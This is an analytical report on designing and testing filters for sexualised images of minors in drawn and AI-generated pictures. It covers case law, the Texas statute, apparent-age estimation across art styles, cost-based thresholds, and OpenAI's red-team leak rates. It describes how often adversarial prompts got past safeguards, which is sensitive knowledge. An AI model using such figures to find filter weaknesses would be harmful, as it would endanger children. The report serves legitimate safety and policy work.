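A service that restyles uploads already has the evidence that the police had to reconstruct. If a user uploads a photograph and asks for an anime version, the service should apply the photographic rule whatever the output looks like, because the output comes from a photograph. The log should record that the input was a photograph.

Pictures generated from text alone are harder to classify. A prosecutor could argue that everything a model makes is derived from the photographs it was trained on. If that were right, nearly every AI-generated cartoon would legally be a photograph, and the conditions for prohibited images would rarely matter for AI. Ofcom's guidance doesn't go that far, because it doesn't treat pictures that are easily distinguishable from photographs as photographic.

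### What courts have said about drawings

In the United States, the definition of "indistinguishable" excludes drawings, so prosecutors usually rely on obscenity law, particularly section 1466A. The paragraph on altered images of identifiable minors doesn't repeat that exclusion, so it could arguably cover a recognisable cartoon of a real child. This is another reason to keep track of source photographs.

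Dwight Whorley received 20 anime cartoons on a computer in a Virginia state employment office. On appeal, he argued that section 1466A covers only real children. He reasoned that its first branch must mean an actual minor, because it refers to "a minor" while the second refers to an image that "is, or appears to be, of a minor". In *US v. Dwight Whorley* (2008), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit rejected this argument because the section lists drawings and cartoons and specifies that the minor need not exist. Whorley's free-speech argument failed because the first branch bans only obscene images. According to Stanford CIS (2009), Judge Gregory dissented in part and would have limited the provision to actual children. Whorley's 20-year sentence also reflected photographs of real children and a previous conviction.

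Christopher Handley, who had ordered manga from Japan, made an argument more relevant to measurement. He said that drawn characters have no age, that observers would give very different estimates, and that a drawn 16-year-old may look no different from a drawn 19-year-old. In *United States v. Handley* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Iowa held that the statute was clear enough anyway. It reasoned that "minor" has a fixed meaning, "appears to be" has a plain one, and the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt addresses close cases. The judge didn't deny that viewers might disagree about a drawn figure's age. At trial, serious doubt about that age should lead to an acquittal, but a filter won't allow for such doubt unless its builder designs it to.

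Handley did win on another point. The judge struck down the section's second branch because it covers images that are neither obscene nor of real children. The government had argued that the listed acts were obscene in themselves, but conceded that this theory came from its own briefs and that no court had yet supported it. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, though it adds to the doubts that *Anderegg* raised about that branch. Handley later pleaded guilty, and the judge sentenced him to six months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, 2010).

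Other countries have given very different answers. In *McEwen v Simmons* (2008), a man who had sexual cartoons based on *The Simpsons* argued that its characters aren't "persons". The Supreme Court of New South Wales held that the word includes imaginary people, and that a figure can depict a person even if it departs from realistic human anatomy.

Sweden's Supreme Court acquitted a manga translator in 2012 after lower courts had convicted him over 39 drawings. It reasoned that nobody could mistake the imaginary figures for real children, and that punishing possession would restrict freedom of expression more than necessary. The court considered one drawing realistic enough to count as child pornography but held that his possession of it was justifiable.

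These courts focused on different properties of a drawing. The New South Wales decision depended on whether the figure represented a person, so realism made little difference. The Swedish decision depended largely on whether anyone could take the figure for a real child, and the American ones depended on obscenity. A company would need more information than a single "cartoon" label to follow all three approaches.

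### A statute that names cartoons

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 20* passed with no votes against it and took effect on 1 September 2025. It covers obscene material with a depiction that "appears to be" of a child under 18, whether the image shows an actual child, is a cartoon or animation, or comes from AI or other software. Promoting such material, possessing it or accessing it to view is a crime. The law also makes it a crime to use an image of a real child with the intent to train an AI model to produce child pornography.

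Critics called the Texas law unconstitutional, citing *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, according to *Texas Senate Bill 20*. They warned that it could discourage people from making or reading anime, manga and graphic novels. The Comic Book Legal Defense Fund, an American free-speech group, promised to support anyone wrongly accused. The two laws are not fully comparable, because Texas included obscenity in its definition and Congress had left it out of the 1996 definition at issue in *Free Speech Coalition*.

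The ban on possession looks more vulnerable after *Anderegg*, because the Texas offence makes no exception for the home. The ruling could become a constitutional test for the Texas law, according to WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026). The ruling doesn't bind courts in Texas, which is in a different federal circuit, and no lawsuit against the statute seems to have surfaced. A court could also protect private possession and leave the rest of the law in force, which would do little for a company that distributes images.

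The obscenity requirement may protect lawful comics less in practice than in court, because a platform that sees only a single panel and worries about a possible felony may delete the panel.

### How photographic a picture looks

Flat cartoons and photographs are easy to tell apart, but a generator can produce anything in between, such as a character with realistic skin and enormous eyes. The CPS tells prosecutors to consider whether an image, if printed, would look like a photograph. A company can ask a panel of viewers almost the same question and record the share who say yes.

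That share differs from the share who believe the person is real, which the US definition requires. For example, a photograph of a puppet looks like a photograph without making anyone believe the puppet is a real person.

Viewers may lean towards "photograph" when they are unsure. In a 2016 study, Olivia Holmes, Martin Banks and Hany Farid found that people had considerable difficulty telling computer-generated portraits from photographic ones and were more likely to call an image photographic. They had more trouble than viewers in a similar experiment five years earlier, when computer graphics were less realistic. The public's idea of what a rendering looks like may have changed, so labels for glossy renderings may need updating even if the pictures are the same.

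Some of this uncertainty doesn't affect the result. Suppose half the panel says a rendering looks like a photograph. If the image would meet the conditions for a prohibited image, it would almost certainly be indecent as well, so possessing it is an offence either way. If it isn't indecent, neither offence applies. The company needs a default only for images that are indecent but not prohibited, and it can reserve its most careful reviewers for those.

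### How old a drawn figure looks

Artists commonly draw a realistic adult about seven and a half heads tall. In chibi, a Japanese style with tiny bodies and huge heads, an adult may be only two or three heads tall, a smaller ratio than a real toddler's. Large eyes, small noses and smooth skin are common in anime characters of all ages. Software that learned to associate these features with youth in photographs could easily mistake adult characters for children.

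People can partly adjust for style when judging a character's age. Few would mistake a round-headed cartoon grandfather with a walking stick for a child. Viewers rely on clothes, hair, wrinkles, posture and height compared with other characters. These cues are weaker when a young adult appears alone, and some viewers know a style's conventions better than others.

The brewery could measure the effect by having an artist draw the same ten adults and ten teenagers, all clothed and at a barbecue, in four styles from flat cartoon to nearly photographic. Each panel member would see each character in only one style. If 12% of viewers say that the adults look under 18 in the most realistic style and 45% say so in chibi, the style has added 33 percentage points. The brewery should then fit a separate curve for each style to convert the software's age estimates into the predicted share of viewers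 who would say that a character looks under 18.

The brewery should also compare regular manga readers' labels with other people's. If manga readers recognise adults that others take for teenagers, their labels may be closer to what the artist intended but further from an ordinary person's impression. English criminal procedure gives some support to relying on the ordinary person's impression. According to CPS guidance, the age of a child in a photograph is for the jury to decide, and expert evidence on it is inadmissible. If courts apply the same rule to drawings, a specialist in anime conventions couldn't testify about a character's age either.

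A character's official age counts no more than a caption does. If the brewery's website gives its chibi mascot's age as 34 but most viewers of an advert think he looks 12, the advert still breaks the house rule.

A character known as a child can also be drawn as an adult. A fan might draw a famous cartoon schoolboy as a bearded 40-year-old at a class reunion, holding a pint. A filter that recognises characters would flag the picture, but an ordinary viewer would see a middle-aged man, so the brewery could sensibly approve it. A company might still refuse sexual pictures of the character at any age, but it should record that as its own policy, not as a finding about how old he looks.

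There is little evidence on how well classifiers handle drawings. The main datasets and tests for age estimation, including NIST's, use photographs, and there doesn't seem to be a standard public benchmark for the apparent age of drawn characters. Neither SafetyKit's figure for drawings nor OpenAI's three groups for GPT-4o shows how often software mistakes a drawn adult for a child. A company that wants to filter stylised images will therefore have to run its own tests, which should include many lawful drawings of adults.

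### One rule for every style, or several

The simplest policy applies the same strict rule to photographs, renderings and cartoons. Nobody has to decide where the photographic category ends, and the result doesn't change because a user asks for watercolour. It is also easier to operate in Texas and Australia, where a cartoon can be illegal. The best argument for it is that a lenient rule for drawings would leave some images of real victims online. In the Nelson case, hundreds of cartoon-like images came from photographs of real children, and the police often needed chat records to find out which ones. A platform that hosts such pictures usually has no comparable evidence.

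How much lawful material the strict rule blocks depends on what it covers. If it applied the standard of indecency to every drawing, it could block sex-education diagrams and graphic novels about growing up, most of which are lawful. *Possession of prohibited images of children* (2013) argues that even the narrower offence of possessing prohibited images is too broad and that lawmakers should limit it.

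The same rule can also affect one art form far more than another. Suppose a comics site hosts 20,000 drawings of adults, and a filter developed on photographs wrongly flags 2% of photographs of adults but 25% of drawings of them. It would flag 5,000 of the site's drawings, compared with 400 if its error rate were the same as for photographs. Most of the affected artists would draw in styles with large eyes and small bodies.

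Rules that differ by style avoid much of this damage, but they need a reliable style classifier, which could still apply the lenient rule to a realistic image by mistake. They also depend on a moral distinction that not everyone accepts. No child is victimised in making a wholly invented drawing, a point central to the reasoning in *Free Speech Coalition*. But some people think sexual drawings of children are harmful even if no real child was involved, and many services don't want to host them even where they are lawful.

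A workable compromise is to keep the ban the same for every style but vary how the filter measures age. The company would refuse explicit sexual content with any figure that viewers take for a child, whether drawn or photographic, and would use separate age curves for each style so that the filter doesn't automatically classify a chibi adult as a child. For milder content, drawings could have more freedom than photographs, unless the service knows that a drawing was made from a photograph. The ban would still be wider than UK law, because it would cover some drawings that don't meet all the conditions for a prohibited image.

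A company that prohibits more than the law does should keep its legal findings separate from its policy decisions. The British Board of Film Classification says it did this with one film submission, concluding that the work didn't violate the 2009 Act but that scenes sexualising children breached the separate "harm" provisions of the Video Recordings Act 1984. A filter log can record the same distinction, so that a drawing that breaks only the company's policy isn't logged as a crime.

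The burden on artists also depends on what the service does. When a generator wrongly declines a request, the artist loses one picture and can draw it by hand, but an author may lose years of work and an income when a comics site wrongly deletes a published series. The site should have someone read the story before removing it, unless a picture in it is clearly illegal whatever the context.

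## Choosing the threshold

A comics site should require stronger evidence before deleting a series than an image generator requires before declining one picture. A company can work out its threshold from how bad it would be to block acceptable content and how bad it would be to allow prohibited content.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let *p* be the probability that a picture violates the rule, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Letting the picture through does harm only if it violates, so the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Blocking it does harm only if it is acceptable, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Blocking is the better choice when:

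*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 99 times worse than a false alarm, the company should block every picture with more than a 1% chance of violating the rule. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should block every picture above 50%. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so managers don't have to measure how bad each mistake is separately. They can decide how many acceptable pictures they would block to stop one violating picture.

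The ratio depends on what the filter does with a flag. The ratios below are only illustrations.

| Action | Harm if the picture was acceptable | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to show a generated picture | The user tries again | 99 | 1% |
| Remove an upload | The user loses a post | 19 | 5% |
| Close an account | The user loses messages, photographs and perhaps income | 1 | 50% |

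A miss costs less in the last row partly because the service can still remove the picture while it leaves the account open.

Anyone who runs a working filter has accepted some ratio of wrongly declined pictures to misses, whether or not they wrote it down, because a filter that blocked everything with a probability above zero would block every picture. Some people will object that no number of declined barbecue pictures can be weighed against one image of an abused child, but a better objection is that misses aren't all equally bad. Most people would consider it worse to miss a picture of someone who looks 6 than one of someone who might be 17 or 18. A company can handle this by using a larger *M*, and therefore a lower threshold, when the person looks very young.

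### When violations are rare

Consider a generator that makes 1,000,000 pictures, of which 100 violate the rule. Its operator can run the filter at either of two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Violating pictures blocked | 95 | 85 |
| Violating pictures missed | 5 | 15 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
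| Precision | 0.9% | 7.8% |
| Total cost, if a miss equals 99 false alarms | 10,494 | about 2,485 |

At the lower threshold, more than 99 in 100 flags are wrong, even though the false positive rate is only 1%. This is because 1% of the 999,900 acceptable pictures is about a hundred times the number of violating ones.

Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one stops ten more violating pictures but causes about 9,000 more false alarms, or 900 for each extra picture stopped. The operator should make this change only if a miss is more than 900 times worse than a false alarm. That ratio isn't absurd for CSAM if a false alarm only denies a user one picture, but it would be absurd for the brewery's house rule.

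On a large service, even a low false positive rate blocks many acceptable images. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If nearly all of those are acceptable, a filter with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly block about 40 million a week, and one with a 0.1% rate about 4 million. Spending 30 seconds reviewing each wrongly blocked image would take about 8,300 reviewers working 40 hours a week at the 1% rate, and about 830 at the 0.1% rate.

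The base rate also varies within a service. If 10,000 of a million pictures violated the rule instead of 100, the same filter at the lower threshold would flag 9,500 pictures correctly and 9,900 wrongly, so nearly half its flags would be right. A product that attracts more misuse can therefore act on lower scores than one used mostly to make birthday cards.

### Turning a score into a probability

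The cost rule needs a probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Developers commonly train a classifier on a set with far more violating pictures than real traffic contains, because it learns little from a set with one in ten thousand. If half of the training pictures were violating, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 *in that set*. To get the odds in real traffic, the company multiplies them by the real ratio of violating to acceptable pictures:

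19 × (100 / 999,900) ≈ 0.0019, a probability of about 0.2%

A picture that scores 0.95 therefore has well below a 1% chance of violating the rule. To block only pictures with more than a 1% chance, this company would have to set the raw-score threshold at about 0.99. The calculation assumes that the training set differs from real traffic only in its mix, and that the scores were accurate probabilities for the training mix. The company should check the result by labelling a sample of real pictures. For example, about 1% of those with an adjusted probability of 1% should violate the rule.

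OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation model that returns both a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category. Developers can use the flag, which applies OpenAI's threshold, or use the score to set their own. In OpenAI's 2024 tests on text, the model scored 0.872 out of 1 for detecting sexual content involving minors and 0.950 for sexual content in general. These figures summarise precision over the whole range of recall, so they don't show how the model performs at any particular threshold. They also depend on how common violating items were in the tests. The category for minors works only on text, so developers can't use it to judge how old someone in a picture looks.

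If the filter for an appearance-based test predicts the share of viewers who would say "under 18", the company must convert that share into the probability that the picture is violating. Suppose the company treats a picture as violating when more than half of viewers would say "under 18", and the filter predicts 40% for one portrait, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The probability that the true share is above 50% is then about 16%. If the company blocks every portrait with more than a 1% probability of violating, it would block any with a predicted share above about 27%.

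None of these numbers is a legal standard of proof. A score of 0.95 is not equivalent to "beyond reasonable doubt", because a jury has to be sure of the whole charge, including what the defendant knew, and it hears evidence that a filter never receives. There is also no reason to require the same certainty for a conviction and a block, since a mistaken conviction may send someone to prison, while a mistaken block may leave them without a picture. No score corresponds to "reasonable grounds to infer" either, and Ofcom gives no percentage for it.

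The company should apply the statute's wording when it labels pictures. If lawyers decide that "would conclude" means two-thirds of viewers, the company should label a picture as violating when two-thirds of a panel say yes. The threshold then determines how sure the filter must be that the label applies, which depends on how harmful it is to block an acceptable picture compared with allowing a violating one. A company that also raises its threshold because the statute sounds demanding may account for the statute's strictness twice.

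### A safety margin in years

An age filter with a limit of exactly 18 misses many people who look 17, because age estimates are often off by several years. The usual remedy is a higher limit, as in the Challenge 25 policy that shops use. The results below assume that estimates follow a bell curve around apparent age with a standard deviation of 4 years.

| Limit | People who look 17 and pass | People who look 22 and get flagged | People who look 30 and get flagged |
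|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 21 | 16% | 40% | 1% |
| 25 | 2% | 77% | 11% |
| 28 | 0.3% | 93% | 31% |

Raising the limit from 18 to 25 cuts misses among people who look 17 from 40% to about 2%, but it also flags more than three-quarters of people who look 22. The brewery might accept that, since it can hire or generate older-looking people, but a portrait studio whose customers are mostly students could hardly operate.

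Deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can help a company choose the limit. If a service's pictures are spread evenly across apparent ages, someone estimated at 25 has about a 4% chance of looking under 18. A limit of 25 therefore suits a company that considers a miss 24 times worse than a false alarm. If it considers a miss 99 times worse, the limit would be a little over 27. If most of the pictures show people in their thirties, someone estimated at 25 is more likely to look older, and the limit can be lower.

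A single threshold can also protect some children less than others, as the racial gap in the results of OpenAI's CSAM classifier suggests. Lowering the threshold for everyone would catch more of the missed images but also produce more false alarms. Setting a separate threshold for each group would require software to classify the race of the person in every picture, which is unreliable and may be unlawful. Better training data is more promising, but collecting it takes time, and a company may need the lower threshold until then. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that publishing a classifier's performance figures helps other organisations decide where to set thresholds and when to use human review.

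### Requiring two elements at once

Laws on CSAM require sexual content as well as a minor, so a filter for them can flag a picture only when it finds both sexual content and a person who looks under 25. Applying the age limit to every picture would be intolerable, because it would block pictures of school plays, football teams and most student parties.

Suppose software puts someone's age below 25 in 300,000 of a million ordinary pictures. If a separate check for sexual content wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary pictures, and is no more likely to do so when the people look young, only 1,500 pictures trigger both checks. A filter that requires both lets the other 298,500 through, despite the wide age margin. A second check doesn't reduce the brewery's rejections in this way, because under its rule a young-looking face is enough to reject an advert.

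Using two checks together helps less if they make mistakes on the same pictures. Family beach photographs show both children and bare skin, so a sexual-content check that reacts to bare skin will make many of its mistakes on pictures that the age check also flags. A company should include many of these photographs in its tests.

Requiring both elements also lowers recall. If each check catches 95% of what it should and their misses are unrelated, together they catch about 90% of violating pictures. The company can recover some of the lost recall by combining the probabilities before applying a threshold. For example, if there is a 30% chance that a person counts as looking under 18 and a 5% chance that the picture counts as sexual, neither passes a 50% threshold. But if the two are independent, the chance of both is 1.5%, which is enough to block the picture under a 1% threshold. If they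 aren't independent, multiplying gives the wrong answer, and training a model on labels for the combination is safer.

A filter can also use a person's apparent age to change the threshold for other content, without blocking anything on age alone. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which covers the company's video generator, says that when classifiers detect a possible minor in an uploaded image or video, OpenAI applies tighter thresholds to whatever the user generates from it. A young-looking adult mistaken for a minor then loses some creative freedom but can still use the service.

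### OpenAI's figures on misses and over-blocking

OpenAI's 2026 documents on its image generators give detailed figures on harmful pictures that get through. For Images 2.5, the company ran prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and compared its two new models, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0.

| Model | Harmful pictures shown, all prompts | Harmful pictures shown, prompts for sexual content |
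|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 1.64% | 2.07% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 1.09% | 0.52% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 1.41% | 1.04% |

Sunburst showed harmful sexual pictures at a quarter of the rate of the older model, Images 2.0, but OpenAI reports that none of the differences between the models' rates of harmful pictures is statistically significant. These two rates could come from only 193 prompts, with one harmful picture from Sunburst and four from Images 2.0. For extremism, both new models have a rate of 0.00%, and the percentages could come from as few as 39 prompts. A model with a true rate of about 7% could still show no harmful pictures in 39 attempts.

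These figures also depend on the generator. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0, the combined recall of the two checks was 96.1% in standard mode but 87.5% in thinking mode. The share of prompts that ended in a harmful picture was still about the same (0.9% and 0.8%), because the thinking model produced far fewer violating pictures before the checks were applied. An operator who looked only at recall might lower the threshold for thinking mode and block more acceptable pictures than necessary.

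Neither card gives a false positive rate, so a system that blocked every picture would get a perfect result. The Sora 2 card is more useful for choosing a threshold because it reports both false positives and false negatives.

| Category in the Sora 2 test | Unsafe content blocked | Harmless content wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Adult sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
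| Adult sexual content, with a likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

The self-harm filter caught the most unsafe content but also wrongly blocked the most harmless content, which may suggest that OpenAI set a lower threshold there. But some categories may be harder to filter than others, since the filter for sexual content did better on both measures when a likeness was involved. A filter that wrongly blocks 3.8% of harmless videos would block 38,000 in a million. The real figure is probably lower, because the test was developed from adversarial prompts, and its harmless examples may resemble forbidden content more than ordinary requests do. The table has no row for sexual content involving minors, the category where readers would most want both numbers.

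### When a person should decide

A company can also use two thresholds. It passes pictures below the lower one, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a reviewer. Let *R* be the harm and expense of a review, including the reviewer's time and exposure to disturbing material. If reviewers make no mistakes, review is better than passing the picture when *p* > *R*/*M*, and better than blocking it when *p* < 1 − *R*/*F*.

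If a wrongful account closure and a missed offender each count as a loss of 100, and a review as a loss of 2, a person should decide every case where the estimated probability of an offence is between 2% and 98%. If an image generator is deciding whether to show a picture, and a false alarm counts as 1, a miss as 99 and a review still as 2, no case should go to review, because declining the picture loses at most 1. Few users would wait an hour for a review anyway.

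Reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the band. If there are too few reviewers to cover it, the company can have them review the pictures in order of expected harm. Google's Content Safety API does something similar. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind*, the API assigns each item a priority for review, and a higher priority means the item is more likely to be CSAM.

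The same guide recommends human review of "high-confidence or high-severity signals". This is compatible with reviewing only a middle band before blocking, because reporting someone to the police requires a higher threshold than blocking content. If a mistaken police report counts as a loss of 1,000 and a review as a loss of 2, automatic reporting makes sense only above 99.8% confidence, and hardly any classifier's scores are reliable at that level. A company can therefore block content flagged with high confidence immediately and still have a person review it before reporting anyone. ROOST reports that organisations can get free access to OpenAI's CSAM classifier only if they have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC.

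A company can act on less certain flags when the penalty is mild, because an innocent user recovers much more easily from losing access for a day than from losing an account. Newsroom America reports that when someone tries to find abusive material through ChatGPT, OpenAI now shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

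Counting repeated flags works only if false alarms are spread at random, which isn't true for apparent age. With a limit of 18 and the error spread used above, a portrait of someone who looks 22 has a 16% chance of being flagged. That person could expect about three flags in 20 portraits, while someone who looks 30 might never get one. A "three strikes" rule based on age flags would mostly penalize adults for looking young, so a reviewer should check the pictures before any penalty is applied.

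### False accusations

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco took photographs of his toddler's infection because a nurse had asked for them before a video appointment. His phone copied them to Google's servers, where the company's AI flagged them as CSAM. Google closed his account and reported him, and he lost his email, contacts, photographs and phone number. The police investigated and found that he had committed no crime. Kashmir Hill, who reported the case in *The New York Times* in August 2022, wrote that Google still refused to restore the account. A father in Houston had a similar experience.

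A higher threshold might not have helped either man. The pictures showed an undressed child, so a good classifier could reasonably have given them a high score. According to Hill, a human moderator would also have looked at the San Francisco father's photographs after the AI flagged them. The moderator didn't know the medical reason for them, but the father could have explained it if Google had asked before closing the account. Google could also have restricted photo sharing during the investigation and left his email and phone working.

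In July 2025 the BBC reported that Instagram had banned people after wrongly accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Instagram's owner, Meta, restored the accounts of three men after BBC journalists raised their cases with its press office. One of the men said he had lost sleep and felt isolated. More than 100 people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them, though not all had faced this accusation. These reports don't establish Meta's error rate or whether a threshold was at fault, but they suggest that the ordinary appeal process failed the three men.

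Even a tiny false positive rate can produce many such cases. If a million people each upload 500 pictures a year and the filter wrongly flags one acceptable picture in a million, the result is about 500 false accusations a year. The company should count these harms in *F* when it sets the threshold for closing accounts or reporting people, and use a much smaller *F* when it only declines a picture.

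### Britain's rules on the balance

Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) sets out how certain services should configure hash-matching software that checks uploads against known intimate images shared without consent. The measure doesn't cover classifiers, but perceptual hashing also has a threshold, because the operator decides how similar two hashes must be to count as a match.

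The draft calls for "an appropriate balance between precision and recall" and doesn't give a number for either. Providers should take account of three matters:

- the service's risk of intimate image abuse, including any available information about how common such images are on it
- the proportion of detected content that is a false positive
- how well the provider's systems identify false positives

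The proportion in the second item is the share of flags that are wrong, not the false positive rate. In the earlier example of a million pictures, this share would be 99% at the lower threshold and 92% at the higher one, while the false positive rates are 1% and 0.1%. A provider that reported the false positive rates instead would make its filter look far better than it is on Ofcom's measure.

The draft also calls for human moderators to check an appropriate proportion of matches. To set that proportion, providers should consider how reliable the technology has proved, how severely the people depicted might be harmed and how a wrong decision would affect the person who posted the picture. The last two are close to *M* and *F* in the cost rule. Some databases include fingerprints of pictures that nobody had confirmed as intimate image abuse when the fingerprints were added. A moderator must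 review the first match to each of these. After that, a provider that is confident enough in the technology can remove matches automatically.

Providers should keep a written record of how they struck the balance and review it at least every six months. Providers of image generators may need to review it more often, because an updated model that draws younger-looking people can change both the base rate and the age software's errors on the day it is released.

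## Testing the filter against what courts would decide

A filter can closely match the judgments of a company's own panel of viewers and still disagree with the courts, which have the final say on what a statute covers. Comparing its results with verdicts is hard because a verdict also depends on the defendant's knowledge and on any defence, which a filter can't assess.

A company can test the narrower question of whether a fact-finder, meaning the jury, magistrates or judge who decides the facts of a case, would find one element met. Suppose the brewery's house rule were a criminal law and prosecutors charged an advertising agency with breaking it. The jury would have to decide whether the man in the advert looks under 18 and whether the agency knew it was publishing that picture. The brewery can check its filter only against the jury's likely answer to the first question.

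### Why rulings make a poor test set

Most cases end without a ruling on how a picture looks. According to the Pew Research Center, 89.5% of defendants in US federal criminal cases in fiscal year 2022 pleaded guilty, and about 2% went to trial. Strahler, Nelson and Handley all pleaded guilty, so no jury decided whether their images met the legal tests.

When a case does reach a jury, the verdict covers the whole charge. Jurors who acquit the agency may think the man looks 25, or think he looks 16 but doubt what the agency knew. An acquittal is therefore weak evidence that a picture is acceptable. A conviction is better evidence that the images met every element, but one charge can cover many images, and the verdict doesn't show which ones convinced the jury.

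Prosecutors also tend to choose the clearest images. Suppose they brought charges only over pictures in which at least 90% of viewers would see a child. A filter that flagged only those pictures would match every conviction but miss all the pictures in which between half and 90% of viewers would see a child.

The disputes that judges write about aren't typical either. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the two sides in a civil case usually settle if they can both predict the result, so an unusually large share of the cases that reach trial could go either way. In criminal cases about images, the dispute has often been about something other than appearance. *Anderegg* was about possession at home, and *Hussain* was partly about what the defendant knew.

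Filter developers can't see the images courts have ruled on. US federal law requires CSAM evidence to stay in the custody of the government or the court, and judgments usually describe an image in a line or two. Even a complete record of verdicts would give developers labels without the images.

### Judgments and charging guidance

A company can use those short descriptions to test its written rule. For example, it can give a reviewer the facts of *Goodland*, the case about two photographs taped together like a hinge, and have the reviewer use the company's questions to decide whether the object looks like a photograph. The court decided it did not. If the reviewer reaches a different answer, the questions probably misstate the law.

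There may be only a few dozen suitable cases, and judges describe the content after they have reached a decision. If a description mentions "a girl of about 12", the reviewer has nothing left to decide about age.

Charging guidance draws on prosecutors' experience of many more cases. In England and Wales, prosecutors normally charge someone only if a court is more likely than not to convict, so the CPS's guidance is partly a forecast of what courts will accept. But prosecutors also consider whether a case is in the public interest. For the 2026 offence on pornography in which someone is, or pretends to be, under 16, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires the Director of Public Prosecutions to consent to a prosecution. An image can therefore meet a statutory test without leading to a charge. If a company labelled every such image acceptable, its filter would be too lenient.

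### Panels of lawyers

Lawyers can judge individual pictures that guidance doesn't cover. The brewery might recruit ten, half of them prosecutors and half defence lawyers, and show them 400 lawful portraits without the filter's scores or one another's answers. For each portrait, they would say whether the person looks under 18 to them and estimate the chance that a jury would be sure of it. The brewery needs the estimates, and comparing them with the lawyers' own impressions helps show whether the lawyers are only restating those impressions.

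Lawyers' forecasts can be badly wrong. In a study published in 2010, Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 481 US lawyers to set a minimum goal for a case heading to trial and estimate their chance of achieving it. The result fell short of the goal in 44% of cases, and the lawyers were overconfident on average. They were predicting their own cases, so lawyers with no client to represent may be more realistic. The brewery can check for overconfidence by including portraits that a large public panel has already judged. If lawyers are 90% sure that a jury would see a minor in a portrait that splits the public evenly, their forecasts need correcting.

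Lawyers are most useful for elements with a technical legal meaning, such as whether a drawing is "derived from" a photograph. They have no special authority on how old someone looks, which English law leaves to the jury.

### Mock juries

Unlike a survey, a mock jury includes discussion. Twelve members of the public see a portrait, hear the instruction that they must be sure, talk it over and vote. A US federal jury must be unanimous to convict. An English jury normally must be too, but the judge can eventually accept a majority of ten.

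These rules can make a jury much stricter than the public as a whole. The table gives the chance of each result if twelve randomly chosen jurors vote on their first impressions.

| Public who would say "under 18" | At least 7 of 12 jurors agree | At least 10 agree | All 12 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 75% | 95% | 39% | 3% |
| 90% | more than 99% | 89% | 28% |

A company that labels pictures by majority would count the 60% portrait as violating, but ten jurors would agree about it only 8% of the time before discussion. Discussion changes some votes. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that the side with a majority on the first ballot won about nine times in ten. The brewery could measure how much discussion changes people's first impressions by running mock juries on about 30 disputed portraits.

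Kalven and Zeisel also had trial judges record how they would have decided 3,576 cases, and the judges agreed with the juries in about 78% of them. When they disagreed, the judge would usually have convicted. These were verdicts on whole charges, so agreement about a single portrait could be higher or lower. Still, a filter seems unlikely to predict juries almost perfectly when judges in the same courtroom couldn't.

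Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison, which may make them more willing to say they are sure. Like any public panel, they can judge only lawful pictures. Ofcom's lower standard applies when a British platform decides whether to remove a picture, so a criminal jury is the wrong comparison for those decisions.

### What hotlines find

Hotline analysts come closest to giving each real image a legal label, because they have authority to view the material and they apply the criminal definitions. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) reported on 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark web forum in a month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal.

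| Assessment under UK law | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal pseudo-photograph | 2,562 | 23% |
| Criminal prohibited image | 416 | 4% |
| Neither | 8,130 | 73% |

About 86% of the criminal images therefore looked like photographs. The last row shows that even on a forum where people shared abuse images, most of the pictures that analysts selected met neither legal test. A company that labelled everything from such a forum as illegal would therefore train its filter to put the legal boundary in the wrong place.

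The split may have changed since. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* reports that AI-generated imagery appeared significantly more realistic in 2025. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated child sexual abuse videos that year, up 26,385%, which implies 13 the year before. It assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos across 2024 and 2025, but the factsheet doesn't separate photographic from non-photographic ones or give the number that analysts found criminal.

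Hotline labels have their own biases. Analysts label what the public reports and what they find by searching, a very different mix from the uploads on an ordinary service. No defence lawyer challenges their decisions. If they leave out teenagers whose age is doubtful, as the UK police analysts did, a filter could do very well on hotline images and still perform poorly on images of people close to 18.

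### How many cases, and how much agreement

A small test can't establish that a filter rarely misses anything, whoever provides the labels. If the filter misses a share *m* of violating pictures, the chance that it catches all *n* in a test is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still give a perfect result 5% of the time is the solution of:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is approximately *m* = 3/*n*

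| Violating pictures tested, with no misses | Miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

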